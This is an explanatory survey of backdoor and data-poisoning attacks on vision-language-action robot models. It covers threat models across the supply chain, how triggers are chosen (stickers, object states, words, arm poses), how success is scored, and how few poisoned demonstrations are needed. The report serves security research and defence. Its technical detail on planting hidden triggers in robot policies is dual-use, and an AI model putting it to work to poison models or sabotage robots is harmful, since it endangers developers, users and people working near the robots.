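# Supply-chain attacks on robot and vision-language-action models: poisoned data, compromised components and detection

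## What is a supply-chain attack on a robot model?

A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through something the victim chose to install. In ordinary software, that might be a code library whose latest update contains malicious instructions. Robot developers now also install datasets and trained neural networks made by others, since few make all of their own. An attacker who alters one of these before the developer receives it can plant a fault that stays hidden during testing and takes effect only when a cue the attacker chose appears in front of the robot.

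The robots discussed here run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and a written or spoken instruction and output robot movements. In robotics, a policy is the trained rule that turns a robot's observations into its next actions. Most of the research uses a single robot arm at a table, often in simulation.

### From download to deployment

Suppose a small firm wants a robot arm to pack cups into boxes but cannot afford to train a VLA from scratch. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of π0, a widely used VLA, pretrained it on 10,000 hours of robot recordings. So the firm downloads a base model, a pretrained model that others are meant to adapt. It might choose the SmolVLA model, which is small enough to train on one graphics processor, or the larger GR00T 1.7, an open VLA that NVIDIA offers to users of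 the same robotics software.

Either way, the firm gets a single file containing work by more than one organisation. SmolVLA is adapted from SmolVLM-2, a model for images and text that was not built to control robots. SmolVLM-2 in turn contains the SigLIP image encoder and the SmolLM2 language model. The firm has probably never inspected any of these models, and would not learn much from their raw weights if it did.

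Building a robot model also requires demonstrations. A demonstration, or episode, is a recording of one performance of a task, usually by a person steering the arm by remote control, with the images, instruction and movements stored together. Public collections of demonstrations are growing fast. Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts AI models and data for anyone to download, counted 1,145 robotics datasets on its site in 2024 and 26,991 in 2025, more than in any other category. Much of this data comes from individuals with cheap robot arms. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Alibert and colleagues, 2026) reports over 16,000 datasets in a single shared format, from more than 2,200 contributors, as of September 2025.

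A cautious firm could refuse to use strangers' recordings, but its model would perform worse. When Shukor and colleagues skipped training on community data, SmolVLA scored 51.7% on average across three real tasks, against 78.3% with it. They chose 481 community datasets by robot type, number of episodes, general quality and camera coverage. Many of the written instructions were useless (some read only "Hold" or "Up"), so they had another company's vision-language model write new ones. This cleaning might incidentally remove a malicious cue hidden in the text, but it would do little about one in the images, such as an odd object. It also adds another outside model to the supply chain.

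The firm may also buy data. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) describes one supplier, Micro1, whose roughly 4,000 contributors in 71 countries send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month. They strap cameras to their heads and film themselves cooking, cleaning or gardening, and the company then annotates the footage. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) reports the same trade across India. The videos show human hands and contain no motor commands, so a tampered clip affects a robot's movements less directly than a tampered robot demonstration does. How much less directly depends on how the developer converts the video into motor commands.

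The firm then records some demonstrations and fine-tunes the base model, which means training it further for the firm's own robot and task. Fifty demonstrations can be enough; Shukor and colleagues used that number for each of their real-world tasks. If the firm has no suitable hardware, it rents some or hires a training service to do the fine-tuning.

Software is still needed to connect the model to the arm. LeRobot, the library that Cadene and colleagues describe, reads and commands the motors, records and loads datasets, and trains and runs policies. The policy may run on a separate machine from the robot. SmolVLA, for example, supports a setup in which the robot sends its observations over a network to a "policy server" and receives movements back.

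### How a VLA produces movement

SmolVLA is a useful example because its developers published the details. Each time it runs, the model receives the current images from two or three cameras, the instruction, and the positions of the arm's joints. It converts all three into tokens, which are lists of numbers in a common format. Each image becomes 64 tokens, the instruction a few more, and the joint positions one. The language model processes the combined sequence, and SmolVLA uses the internal results from halfway through its layers to save time.

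Those results go to a second, smaller network, the action expert. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the policy outputs at once. SmolVLA's chunks contain 50 actions. For many arms, an action is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one that opens or closes it.

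In the real-robot tests, the arm carried out all 50 actions before the model received a new observation of the scene. At 30 actions a second, the rate used in the same paper's timing analysis, the arm would move for more than a second and a half on a single observation. Other set-ups update the observation more often.

The model learns all this by imitation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, give the standard recipe, known as behavioural cloning. For every moment in every demonstration, the training program compares the action the policy would take with the action the demonstrator took, and it adjusts the policy to shrink the difference. In symbols, it looks for the policy π that minimises the average, over all demonstrations, of

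Σₜ L( π(o₀, …, oₜ ; T), aₜ )

where the o's are the observations up to time t, T is the task, aₜ is the demonstrated action, and L measures the mismatch. SmolVLA's action expert uses a variant: it sees a demonstrated chunk blended with random noise and learns which way to move the numbers to recover the chunk.

This formula does not account for whether a demonstration was a good idea. If a handful of recordings pair a particular object on the table with a particular wrong movement, reproducing that pairing lowers the total just as reproducing correct behaviour does, even though a person watching the recordings might object.

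### Backdoors, triggers and poisoning

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone puts into a model during training and that appears only when a trigger is present, such as an object in view or a word in the instruction. Without the trigger, the model works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The packing firm will test its arm on cups and boxes, but it has no reason to put some arbitrary extra item beside them.

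Data poisoning means altering training data so that a model trained on it learns behaviour the attacker wants. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) define the poisoning rate as M / (N + M), where N is the number of clean examples in the training set and M is the number of altered ones. If two of the firm's 50 demonstrations were altered, the rate would be 4%. *AttackVLA* describes training on such a mixture as learning two tasks at once, the advertised one and the attacker's.

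Poisoning and backdoors are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Poisoning the training data is one way to plant a backdoor, but someone who controls the training run has other ways, such as changing the quantity that training minimises or directly editing the model's weights (the numbers it has learned). The difference matters for defence because a developer who inspects every recording and finds no tampering has ruled out poisoned data but not these other methods. Poisoned data can also make a model worse without any trigger.

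An adversarial attack manipulates a robot's inputs after deployment, and neither term covers it. The attacker leaves the model alone and searches for an input that it handles badly, such as a printed pattern in the camera's view or a string of odd words added to the instruction. This kind of attack exploits a weakness already present in an honestly trained model, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the weakness and picks the cue in advance, so the cue can be unremarkable. Li and colleagues argue that backdoors are also better suited to making a robot do something specific, since training can teach it a sequence of actions it would not otherwise perform.

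A backdoor and an adversarial pattern can look the same to an observer, because in both cases someone puts an object on the table and the arm misbehaves. Replacing the model with a clean copy removes a backdoor, but it doesn't help against an adversarial pattern, since the clean copy will fail in the same way.

The idea of a compromised model supply chain is older than VLAs. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described it for image classifiers in *BadNets*, covering both users who outsource training and users who download a trained model and adapt it. They trained a detector of US traffic signs to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it had a small sticker on it. The detector's average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed close to that of a clean model, but it misclassified more than 90% of the stop signs with stickers. It also misclassified a real stop sign near their office after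 they put a yellow Post-it note on it.

They then retrained a backdoored US model on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. Its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A model without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2% after the same retraining. The backdoor therefore survived in a much weaker form. It still made errors more frequent, but it no longer reliably produced the error the attacker wanted.

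The same paper also examined how people obtained models at the time. In a popular repository of 39 models, 22 entries gave no checksum, the short code that lets a user confirm that a download matches what the publisher posted. Another model's checksum did not match its file, and none of the 24 user comments on that model mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues recommended digital signatures for models. Signatures help against someone who swaps a file in transit, but not against a publisher who signs a malicious model.

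### Who could tamper with what

The packing firm depended on several outside suppliers, each of which could affect the finished robot in a different way. The table lists what an attacker could do from each supplier's position, whether the attacker is the supplier itself or an intruder in its systems.

| Position | What the attacker can change | What the attacker cannot see or control |
|---|---|---|
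| Data contributor | Images, instructions and movements in a dataset they publish | The model's design, weights and training; whether the developer picks, filters or relabels the dataset |
| Paid data provider | Recordings and annotations produced to order, possibly a large share of the total | The model and its training; the other data in the mix; the developer's acceptance checks |
| Training service | The data as used, the quantity that training minimises, and the finished weights | The developer's private tests; the agreed model design; deployment |
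| Base-model publisher | Every weight in the model before release | The data that later users fine-tune on; the model once it is released |
| Component supplier | One part inside the model, such as the image encoder | The rest of the model; the robot data that others add; the eventual use |
| Software maintainer | Code that loads data, trains, runs the policy or commands the motors | Whether and when a developer installs a given version; local tasks and data, unless the code sends them out |

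Researchers have formalized some of these positions as threat models, which state what an experiment assumes its attacker can do. For the data contributor, *CBV* (2026) assumes an attacker who posts a poisoned dataset in a public repository and knows nothing about the victim's model or training procedure. The paper studies attacks on vision-language models and involves no robot, but the same threat model applies directly to the public collections of robot demonstrations.

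A paid provider differs mainly in how much data it supplies and how much it knows. The client tells it what to film, so it may have a fair idea of what the robot is for. Clients and suppliers do check footage, and the founder of another data company, Objectways, told Yang that only about half of what contractors submit is usable. But these checks are for blur, bad framing and missing steps, and a careful attacker would submit video without those faults.

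*BadVLA* (2025) assumes that a malicious training service has full access to the model, but only during training. The attacker can add samples or change the training objective, but cannot alter the model's architecture or interfere with the deployed system. Gu and colleagues add the limit that the service never sees the customer's test data. This protects the customer less than it seems to, because an attacker who keeps ordinary performance high does not need to know which ordinary cases the customer will test.

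The attacker may be the publisher of the base model. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who controls a VLA completely before release but cannot see the users' fine-tuning data or change anything afterwards. Whereas a malicious training service corrupts one customer's robot, a malicious publisher could in principle reach everyone who downloads the model, provided that the backdoor survives whatever those users do to it.

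An attack can also start further up the supply chain, with the supplier of a component. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests several attacks, including BadEncoder, which poisons the image encoder. The targets are again not robots, but the attack is relevant to them because VLA developers often freeze pretrained parts, meaning they leave them unchanged. Shukor and colleagues, for example, froze the whole vision-language part of SmolVLA and trained only the action expert. With this approach, any flaw in the downloaded encoder remains in the deployed model.

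The software row is based on what the code does, because Cadene and colleagues describe a library, not an attack on one. A maintainer could carry out an attack without a machine-learning backdoor, because code between the policy and the motors can change a command after an uncompromised model has issued it. Inspecting the model or its data would not reveal the change.

The rows overlap in practice. Hugging Face hosts the datasets, and its staff built much of LeRobot and SmolVLA. This is convenient for developers, but a single break-in at such a host could compromise components in several rows. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), which studies AI agents that operate software, divides their supply chain into poisoned data, backdoored base models, and the environments in which developers collect training records. Physical robots add the motor-control layer to that list.

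### How experimenters score an attack

Most attacks on VLAs have been tried on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that Liu and colleagues built to study how robots keep learning new tasks over time. It contains 130 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or opening a drawer, with 50 human demonstrations for each. Three suites of ten tasks vary the layout, the objects and the goal, respectively. The other 100 tasks mix these variations, and researchers usually treat ten longer ones as a fourth small suite, called LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10. The benchmark was not designed for security research and does not measure danger. It counts a rollout, which is one attempt by the policy at a task, as a success if every goal condition is met and as a failure otherwise.

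The usual headline figure is the attack success rate (ASR), and papers define it differently. *BadVLA* and Zhou and colleagues share a formula that compares the compromised model with an honest baseline, each tested with and without the trigger:

ASR = (1 − triggered success / baseline triggered success) × (clean success / baseline clean success), capped at 1

"Clean" means no trigger is present. The first factor measures how much of the robot's normal ability disappears when the trigger is there. An extra object on the table can distract any robot, so dividing by the uncompromised model's result in the same scene keeps that effect from counting towards the attack's score. The second factor penalises an attack that damages ordinary performance, since a developer would notice. A compromised model sometimes does slightly better than the uncompromised one on clean tasks, and the cap keeps this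 from pushing the product above 1.

Take a made-up case. The honest model succeeds in 95% of rollouts whether or not the trigger object is in view. The compromised one succeeds in 90% without the trigger and 10% with it. Then

ASR = (1 − 10/95) × (90/95) ≈ 0.895 × 0.947 ≈ 0.85

or about 85%. This is not the share of triggered rollouts that went wrong, which is 90%. Nor does it identify one kind of attack. A clumsier model that managed only 81% on clean tasks and failed every triggered one would also score about 85%, though its owner would be far more likely to send it back. At the extreme, a model that fails at everything scores zero, because its second factor is zero. Two simpler poisoning methods that *BadVLA* used for comparison ended up exactly there: they wrecked the robot in all conditions, so nothing was hidden.

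For attacks that aim only to make the robot fail, Li and colleagues define attack success rate more simply, as one minus the task success rate. The made-up model would score 90% on that measure, but so would an unattacked robot that fails 90% of its tasks. Even the honest baseline would register a 5% "attack success rate" without any attack. Figures from the two definitions should not be compared without conversion.

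Neither definition measures how much control the attacker has over the robot, because both count every failure as the attacker's success. The simulator records only that the cup did not end up where it should, whether the arm froze, dropped the cup, reached for the wrong box or swung at a bystander. An ASR of 85% could therefore come from an attacker who can make the robot do a chosen harmful thing nearly every time, or from one who can only make it stall. Telling these apart requires a separate count of the rollouts in which the robot carried out the actions the attacker specified, which Li and colleagues call targeted success.

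## What can a backdoored robot be made to do, and what sets it off?

Researchers have trained four kinds of hidden behaviour into robot policies, each giving the attacker more control than the last. In the simplest, the robot fails to finish its task when the trigger appears, as in the untargeted attack of *BadVLA*. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) produced this effect on a real arm. *TabVLA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), later revised and renamed *DropVLA*, trained a robot to make one wrong movement, opening its gripper. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced GoBA, which made the robot ignore its instruction and move a different object. BackdoorVLA, which Li and colleagues built for their AttackVLA study, makes the robot carry out a long sequence of movements that the attacker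 chose.

The table gives the main results, with "clean success" again measured without the trigger.

| Hidden behaviour | Policy and setting | Clean success | Result with the trigger | Real robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task fails (State Backdoor, Guo and colleagues) | Five policies, five tasks | 78.6–97.1% | 89.5–98.3% of attempts failed | Yes, an SO-101 arm; all figures in this row |
| Gripper opens (DropVLA, Xu, Zheng and colleagues) | OpenVLA, one LIBERO suite, image trigger | 98.5–99.2% | Gripper opened in 98.7–99.8% | Franka arm with π0-fast: 20% of 200 trials |
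| Robot moves another object (GoBA, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues) | π0, four LIBERO suites | 87.3–99.1% | Attacker's goal completed in 95.1–98.1% | No |
| The same | OpenVLA, four LIBERO suites | 58.9–92.9% | Attacker's goal completed in 53.0–63.1% | No |
| Long chosen sequence (BackdoorVLA, Li and colleagues) | OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, averages over four LIBERO suites | 87.6%, 61.0%, 75.5% | Sequence completed in 75.4%, 51.6%, 48.2% | Franka arm with π0-fast: 50% with the trigger, 60% clean success |

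OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast output movements as tokens, the way a language model outputs words, while π0 outputs continuous motion. The SO-101 is a cheap, 3D-printable arm, and the Franka is a seven-joint arm common in research.

### From failure to chosen behaviour

Guo and colleagues tested five policies on an SO-101 arm, which had to put a block in a bin, open a drawer, press a button, insert a peg and push a tennis ball. They call all five policies VLAs, although ACT and Diffusion Policy don't normally take written instructions. The trigger was a slight change in the arm's starting pose. In 24 of the 25 combinations of policy and task, it made the robot fail more than 90% of the time.

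These are strong results for a real robot, but Guo and colleagues don't report how often unpoisoned policies failed from the same pose, and any policy might fail from an unfamiliar one. Another of their experiments gives some evidence that the backdoor caused the failures. They proposed using the backdoor as a watermark, a hidden mark that shows whether someone trained a model on a particular dataset. When they tried a range of candidate poses on marked models, the true trigger pose produced the strongest response 97.3% of the time. If unusual poses merely disrupted the arm, the true one would be unlikely to stand out so consistently.

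Some of their simulated results show no effect from the attack. On LIBERO's long tasks, the backdoored ACT policy failed 51.7% of attempts without the trigger, and the "attack success rate" with the trigger was 45.7%. Diffusion Policy shows the same pattern, at 53.9% and 43.2%. Li and colleagues warn that ordinary failures can make their own figures harder to interpret too. One of their backdoored SpatialVLA models completed only 14% of the long tasks without the trigger.

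Opening the gripper is easier to attribute to the backdoor, because a working robot should not let go halfway through a lift. Xu, Zheng and colleagues presented the trigger once the object was 9 cm up and counted a success only if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds. It usually opened in less than 0.01 seconds, so the attacker can also control when the robot drops something. The behaviour carried over to tasks that the poisoned data had not covered. When a model trained on one LIBERO suite was tested on another with an image trigger, it opened its gripper in 96% of the 134 rollouts in which the arm got far enough for the trigger to apply.

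On the real Franka arm, however, the attack's success rate was only 20%. The trigger was a blue cube that stayed still on the table, but its position in the image kept shifting because the camera's viewpoint changed. In simulation, moving an image trigger from its trained position to the centre of the picture had cut success from 99.5% to 0.5%. Xu, Zheng and colleagues consider the weak real-world result consistent with this sensitivity to position. Li and colleagues also report 20% for this attack on a Franka arm, but the two papers share four authors and seem to describe the same 200 trials, so this is probably not an independent replication.

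GoBA makes the robot carry out a task the attacker chose. For example, when told to put a tin of soup in a basket, the robot instead picks up the trigger object and sets it down on the right of the work surface. In the main experiment, the trigger was a box with a toxic-material label. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues scored each rollout at one of three levels: the arm touched nothing, it reached for the object but didn't finish the attacker's task, or it completed the task.

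The robot's skill limits what an attacker can make it do. With OpenVLA, the trigger stopped the ordinary task in about 99% of rollouts, but the arm completed the attacker's task in only 58%. In another 37%, the arm reached or picked up the box but didn't deliver it. When the trigger object was a knife, which is hard to grasp, OpenVLA completed the attacker's task in 26% of rollouts and tried without finishing in 59%.

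BackdoorVLA is a more ambitious attack still, since the chosen behaviour need not involve the trigger object. For each simulated task, Li and colleagues picked a different sequence at random from the benchmark's own demonstrations, and they counted a rollout as a success only if the robot reproduced that sequence. This is a strict test of precision, but it demands less learning because the sequences came from the same benchmark used to train the robot's ordinary skills. The trigger therefore mostly switched the robot from one familiar task to another. On the longer tasks, success averaged only 28% across the three models. The π0-fast result is also less certain than it appears in the table, because the paper gives its average as 48% in one place and 43% in another.

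The real-world test used two backdoored versions of π0-fast. When the trigger was present, one was meant to put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish can and the other to put it on a plate. Half the triggered trials succeeded. Without the trigger, the arm failed two in five attempts, which might make a developer suspicious before anyone used the trigger.

Surprisingly, this harder behaviour worked better on the real arm than the gripper release did, although both attacks used π0-fast and a blue cube. The reason may be that BackdoorVLA's trigger also included a phrase in the instruction, which doesn't change when the camera moves. But the attacks differed in other ways, including how the researchers scored them.

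### What can act as a trigger

Once a backdoored robot is in use, the attacker has to expose it to the trigger, unless someone else happens to do so.

Many experiments use a small patch in the camera image, such as a red dot or a white block, as the trigger. Adding the patch digitally requires live access to the robot's video feed, so the backdoor is almost impossible to set off by accident. It is also less useful, because an attacker with that access could already mislead the robot in other ways. A physical sticker doesn't require access to the feed, but somebody has to place it in the camera's view. In Xu, Zheng and colleagues' tests, changing the patch's shape, size or transparency made almost no difference, but moving it could disable the attack. A sticker on a table is therefore less dependable than a patch fixed to one part of the image.

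Everyday objects are more worrying triggers because they can already be in the room. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues found that even a packet of cookies shrunk to a thousandth of its volume could serve as a trigger, achieving the attacker's goal in 52% of rollouts. With one exception, though, the backdoored models responded only to a packet of the size they had seen in training. Extra packets in the scene also made the attack less reliable, and a third one placed close to the original cut its success rate by 35 percentage points.

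*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the computer-vision conference CVPR, used an object's state, not just its presence, as the trigger. Its backdoored π0 failed at least 95% of the time when a cup in the scene was upside down, in each of three positions and at sizes from half to double the original. It failed about 10% of the time when the same cup stood upright or lay on its side. The paper also used background details as triggers, and gives a potted plant and a person in a plaid shirt as examples. Depending on which of the four suites was used, object-state triggers caused failure in 58% to 100% of cases and background triggers in 67% to 100%.

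Cues like these could easily occur by accident. Somebody will eventually leave a cup upside down near a kitchen robot, and the attacker doesn't have to be nearby when it happens. This suits an attacker who wants to cause widespread trouble and doesn't mind when or where. However, a common cue may also appear during the developer's own tests, which makes discovery more likely. A rarer object is less likely to reveal the backdoor, but someone probably has to bring it to the robot.

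Ordinary words can also be triggers. Xu, Zheng and colleagues tried "carefully" and "now", and each made the gripper open in nearly every rollout. The owner of such a robot could accidentally set off the backdoor by asking it to do something carefully. A meaningless string of characters would be much less likely to occur by chance, but the attacker would need a way to insert it into the instruction.

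Researchers disagree about how well words work as triggers. In Li and colleagues' tests of BackdoorVLA, a phrase alone succeeded 67% of the time, an object alone 46%, and the two together 58%. Xu, Zheng and colleagues found images more reliable than words. Their word triggers worked when 5% of the training episodes were poisoned but became erratic with fewer, and a word trigger learned on one suite worked in under 1% of rollouts on another. An and colleagues also found words weaker in preliminary tests. These findings are compatible if words need more poisoned examples than images do and depend more on the instructions resembling those in the training data. Li and colleagues' tests favored words on both counts, because they poisoned 4% of their data and tested on the same suites they trained on.

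A backdoor trained to respond to a word and an image together may still activate when only one is present. One of Xu, Zheng and colleagues' models learned the two together, yet it opened its gripper in every counted rollout with only the image and in 1% with only the word. Adding a rare word would therefore not have helped an attacker prevent accidental activation.

The starting pose is the trigger that most clearly requires an insider. Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker is a maintenance technician, who has a legitimate reason to reset the arm's joints. They add that placing a suspicious object in a closed factory or warehouse would require an insider too. That is fair, but needing an insider narrows the threat. A technician with that access could sabotage the arm directly, so the backdoor's main advantage is that the failure looks like a software fault. A pose could also trigger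 the backdoor by accident, for instance if an honest recalibration left all six joints close enough to the chosen pose. The risk depends on how far the joints can be from that pose and still trigger the backdoor.

### How robots differ from image classifiers

Each action a robot takes changes what its camera sees next, so a single bad movement can leave the arm in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next movements are likely to be worse. At 30 actions a second, a 30-second recording of the kind Guo and colleagues used holds 900 actions. A traffic-sign classifier, by contrast, judges each image separately, so mistaking one sign does not change the next image.

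Because errors build up during a task, a brief disturbance at the right moment may be enough to spoil it. The same build-up makes precise control harder, since it also affects the attacker's own sequence of actions. Li and colleagues attribute BackdoorVLA's poor results on long tasks mainly to the variety of those tasks and the small number of demonstrations. Accumulating error probably contributed as well.

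Because the arm finishes a chunk before it responds to new images, small errors have time to grow. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, show that if an attacker adds a small error δ to each of the K changes in position in a chunk, the arm ends up off course by the sum of those errors:

drift = δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ_(K−1)

An error of 1 mm per action, always in the same direction, becomes 5 cm after 50 actions. Random errors of the same size would partly cancel out, typically leaving the arm about 7 mm off. A policy that used a new observation after every action could correct the drift before it grew, and one that specified absolute positions would not accumulate errors this way.

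Xu, Shang and colleagues introduced the drift only as the gripper neared its target, when the arm has little chance to recover. They also increased it gradually so that the arm wouldn't jerk. To an observer, the result looks like a near miss, which robots often produce without being attacked. In LIBERO tests on π0 and another VLA called VLA-Adapter, the attack succeeded 93.2% of the time, and the clean success rate was 95.3%.

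FlowHijack instead exploits flow matching, the noise-blending method described earlier for SmolVLA, which π0 also uses. In training, the network receives τA + (1 − τ)ε, a blend of a demonstrated chunk A and noise ε with τ between 0 and 1, and learns to output the direction A − ε. In use, the policy starts from pure noise at τ = 0 and follows these directions to a finished movement at τ = 1.

An and colleagues altered the directions the network learns for the early part of this process, so that a small initial error would carry through to the finished movement. They trained two harmful behaviours, one in which the arm goes to a fixed pose and stays there, and another in which a slight offset makes it miss its target. They kept the triggered movements similar in magnitude to normal ones so that unusual speed wouldn't reveal the attack.

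FlowHijack argues that backdoors designed for token-based VLAs don't transfer directly to flow matching, but its comparison supports this only in part. BadVLA's method, adapted to π0, worked at least 95% of the time when the trigger was a white block. When the trigger was an upside-down cup, it worked 11% of the time on the LIBERO-Goal suite, where FlowHijack reached 100%. GoBA had already achieved 97% on π0 using only altered demonstrations, so an attacker can evidently put a backdoor in a flow-matching policy without touching the flow-matching process. FlowHijack lets the attacker use subtler triggers and make the resulting movements look normal.

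### How much physical danger have researchers shown?

Papers on these attacks often warn of injuries. Guo and colleagues mention arms moving unpredictably towards people, and Zhou, Xiao and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that picks up a knife and hurts someone. But the results they report are about whether tasks failed and where objects ended up.

On real robots, backdoors have made an arm drop fried chicken halfway to its destination, put it in the wrong place, fail to get a block into a cup and leave a tennis ball almost where it was. The closest thing to an accident in these experiments involved a model with no backdoor. A printed adversarial pattern made the arm in Li and colleagues' laboratory lose control and hit a rubbish can.

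The more alarming scenes are staged or simulated. In another team's experiment, a robot "cut" a model hand. GoBA's toxic box exists only in simulation, as does a "bomb" that an arm picks up in an illustration by Li and colleagues. Carrying such a box across a table takes the same skill as carrying a tin of soup. The GoBA result shows that the policy will handle an object with a hazard label when trained to, but the experiment includes no people the robot could harm.

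Everything beyond this is inferred from failed tasks, and some inferences are much stronger than others. For a missed grasp to injure a worker, the worker must be within reach, and the arm must hit them hard or be holding something dangerous. Fences, force limits and emergency stops, which the LIBERO tests leave out, must also be missing or fail. The knife scenario depends on even more conditions, because the arm's task in GoBA was only to pick the knife up and set it down elsewhere, and it usually failed.

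The gripper release requires the fewest assumptions, because the attacker doesn't have to steer the arm or know what it is holding. The movement that drops a harmless object from 9 cm in simulation would also drop a pan of hot oil. On the real arm, the release worked in only one of five trials, so it is an unreliable way to hurt a particular person, but it is still a serious fault in any robot that carries hot or heavy things near people.

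## How much poisoned data does it take?

An attacker needs very little poisoned data to make a small robot model fail when a trigger appears. In one test on a real arm, three altered recordings among 320 unaltered ones were enough. Making the robot carry out a whole task the attacker chooses requires more poisoned data, or control over training as well. Public collections hold tens of thousands of recordings, but nobody has tested how much poisoned data either attack needs at that scale.

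### Three altered recordings among 320

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) ran that test with the SmolVLA model and an SO-101 arm. The arm had to pick up a blue Lego brick from anywhere in its workspace and put it on a black square. An experienced operator recorded 400 demonstrations of 15 seconds each. The researchers trained the model on 320 of them and kept the other 80 to measure how closely its movements matched the operator's.

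Each poisoned episode was an edited copy of a clean one, with the video frozen on its first frame, the word "!Imperio" added before the instruction, and every movement replaced with the same fixed pose. An attacker could make these edits on a laptop, without a robot or new footage, but anyone auditing the dataset should find a frozen video easy to spot.

They then trained three models, adding zero, one and three poisoned episodes respectively, and ran each model 120 times. Thirty runs used an ordinary instruction, and the other 90 used one with the trigger word at the beginning, middle or end. A run succeeded if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

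| Poisoned episodes added | Share of the training set | Success with an ordinary instruction | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | 0.3% | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | About 50% | 0% |

The trigger word also lowered the success rate of the model trained without any poison, from about 50% to 27.8%, presumably because its training included no instructions containing nonsense. The word alone therefore accounts for roughly half of the poisoned model's drop to 6.7%, and the poisoned episode accounts for the other half. The one-episode attack scores about 76% under the formula in *BadVLA*, which adjusts for this effect, compared with 93% if every failure is attributed to the attack.

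The arm's movements also suggest that one poisoned episode did not teach the model the attacker's behaviour. Bühler and Schutera scored how closely each model's predicted joint positions matched the 80 held-back recordings, from 0 for the worst match in the experiment to 1 for the best. The model with one poisoned episode scored 0.94 whether or not the trigger word was present. The arm still moved roughly as it should but fumbled the task. The model with three poisoned episodes scored 0.17 with the trigger, because the arm went to the attacker's pose and stayed there.

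The gap between 25 successes in 90 attempts and 6 in 90 is too wide to be explained by chance in the trials. But the researchers trained only one model for each amount of poison, and two training runs on identical data can produce policies of different quality. The three-episode result is more reliable because the success rate and the movement score both collapsed. The claim that poisoning did not affect ordinary behaviour rests on 30 attempts per model, too few to rule out a modest loss in performance.

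The poisoned episodes always had the trigger word at the front, but with three poisoned episodes, the robot also failed every time the word came in the middle or at the end. The arm copied the attacker's pose less exactly in those positions, with a movement score of 0.18 for the middle and 0.27 for the end, compared with 0.05 for the front.

This backdoor is about as easy to learn as a backdoor can be, because the trigger always calls for the same pose and the model doesn't have to look at the scene or plan anything. The number of episodes also understates the amount of poisoned data. At 30 frames a second, a 15-second recording contains 450 frames, so three recordings would supply 1,350 examples of one word paired with one pose.

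### From 320 episodes to 22,900

SmolVLA's developers pretrained it on community recordings, so Bühler and Schutera estimated how many poisoned episodes an attacker would need to contribute to such a collection. The LeRobot community collection has 481 datasets, 22,900 episodes and 10.6 million frames. Applying the 1% rate from their three-episode model gives about 230 poisoned episodes. The average dataset in the collection has 48 episodes, so the attacker would need to add the equivalent of about five datasets, which one determined contributor could do.

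The figure of 230 episodes comes from multiplication, which is valid only if an attack's success depends on the share of episodes that are poisoned. Bühler and Schutera say that the effect at this scale remains an open question. They also cite research on language models suggesting that success depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples, in which case an attacker could need far fewer than 230.

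Other differences make the attack harder than the projection implies. The researchers first trained a shared model on clean data and added the poison only in a second round, so it was among the last things the model learned. Poison in a community collection would come early, and users would then train the model further on their own clean recordings. The experiment also used only one scene and one task, while a community collection covers many of both. A word the model learned in a few of those scenes and tasks might not affect its behavior in the rest.

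The trigger word would probably not have survived the data cleaning either. Shukor and colleagues prompted a model to rewrite the instructions as single sentences of at most 30 characters, starting with an action verb such as "Pick" or "Open". The Lego instruction is 39 characters long even without "!Imperio", so the model would have had to shorten it and would probably have dropped the meaningless word. That would leave some 230 recordings of an arm holding a strange pose, paired with ordinary instructions. These might slightly harm a model trained on them, but they would no longer contain the backdoor's trigger.

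### Does the number matter, or the share?

A larger dataset makes a model harder to backdoor if success depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, because an attacker has to supply more recordings as the dataset grows. If success depends on the absolute number instead, growth increases the risk, because the attacker needs no more recordings than before while the developer has more contributors to check.

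The best evidence comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They increased the amount of text with model size, as developers commonly do, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They then mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

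Training on 250 poisoned documents produced a working backdoor at every model size, while 100 were too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack needed the same share of the training text at every size, the largest model would have required thousands of poisoned documents.

Fine-tuning, which is closer to what most robot developers do, gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. This is probably because clean data almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model almost no examples of ignoring the trigger.

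Whether this carries over to robots may depend on how long developers train. Suppose training draws D examples in total from a dataset with N clean examples and M poisoned ones. On average, the number of times the model meets a poisoned example is

E = D × M / (N + M)

If training goes through the data once, adding clean data makes training longer but doesn't reduce the number of times the model sees poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned with a single pass. Robot developers often go over a small dataset many times and set the length of training in advance, so the number of times the model sees poisoned examples depends on their share of the data. With the same amount of training, three poisoned episodes among 22,900 clean ones would come up about 71 times less often than three among 320.

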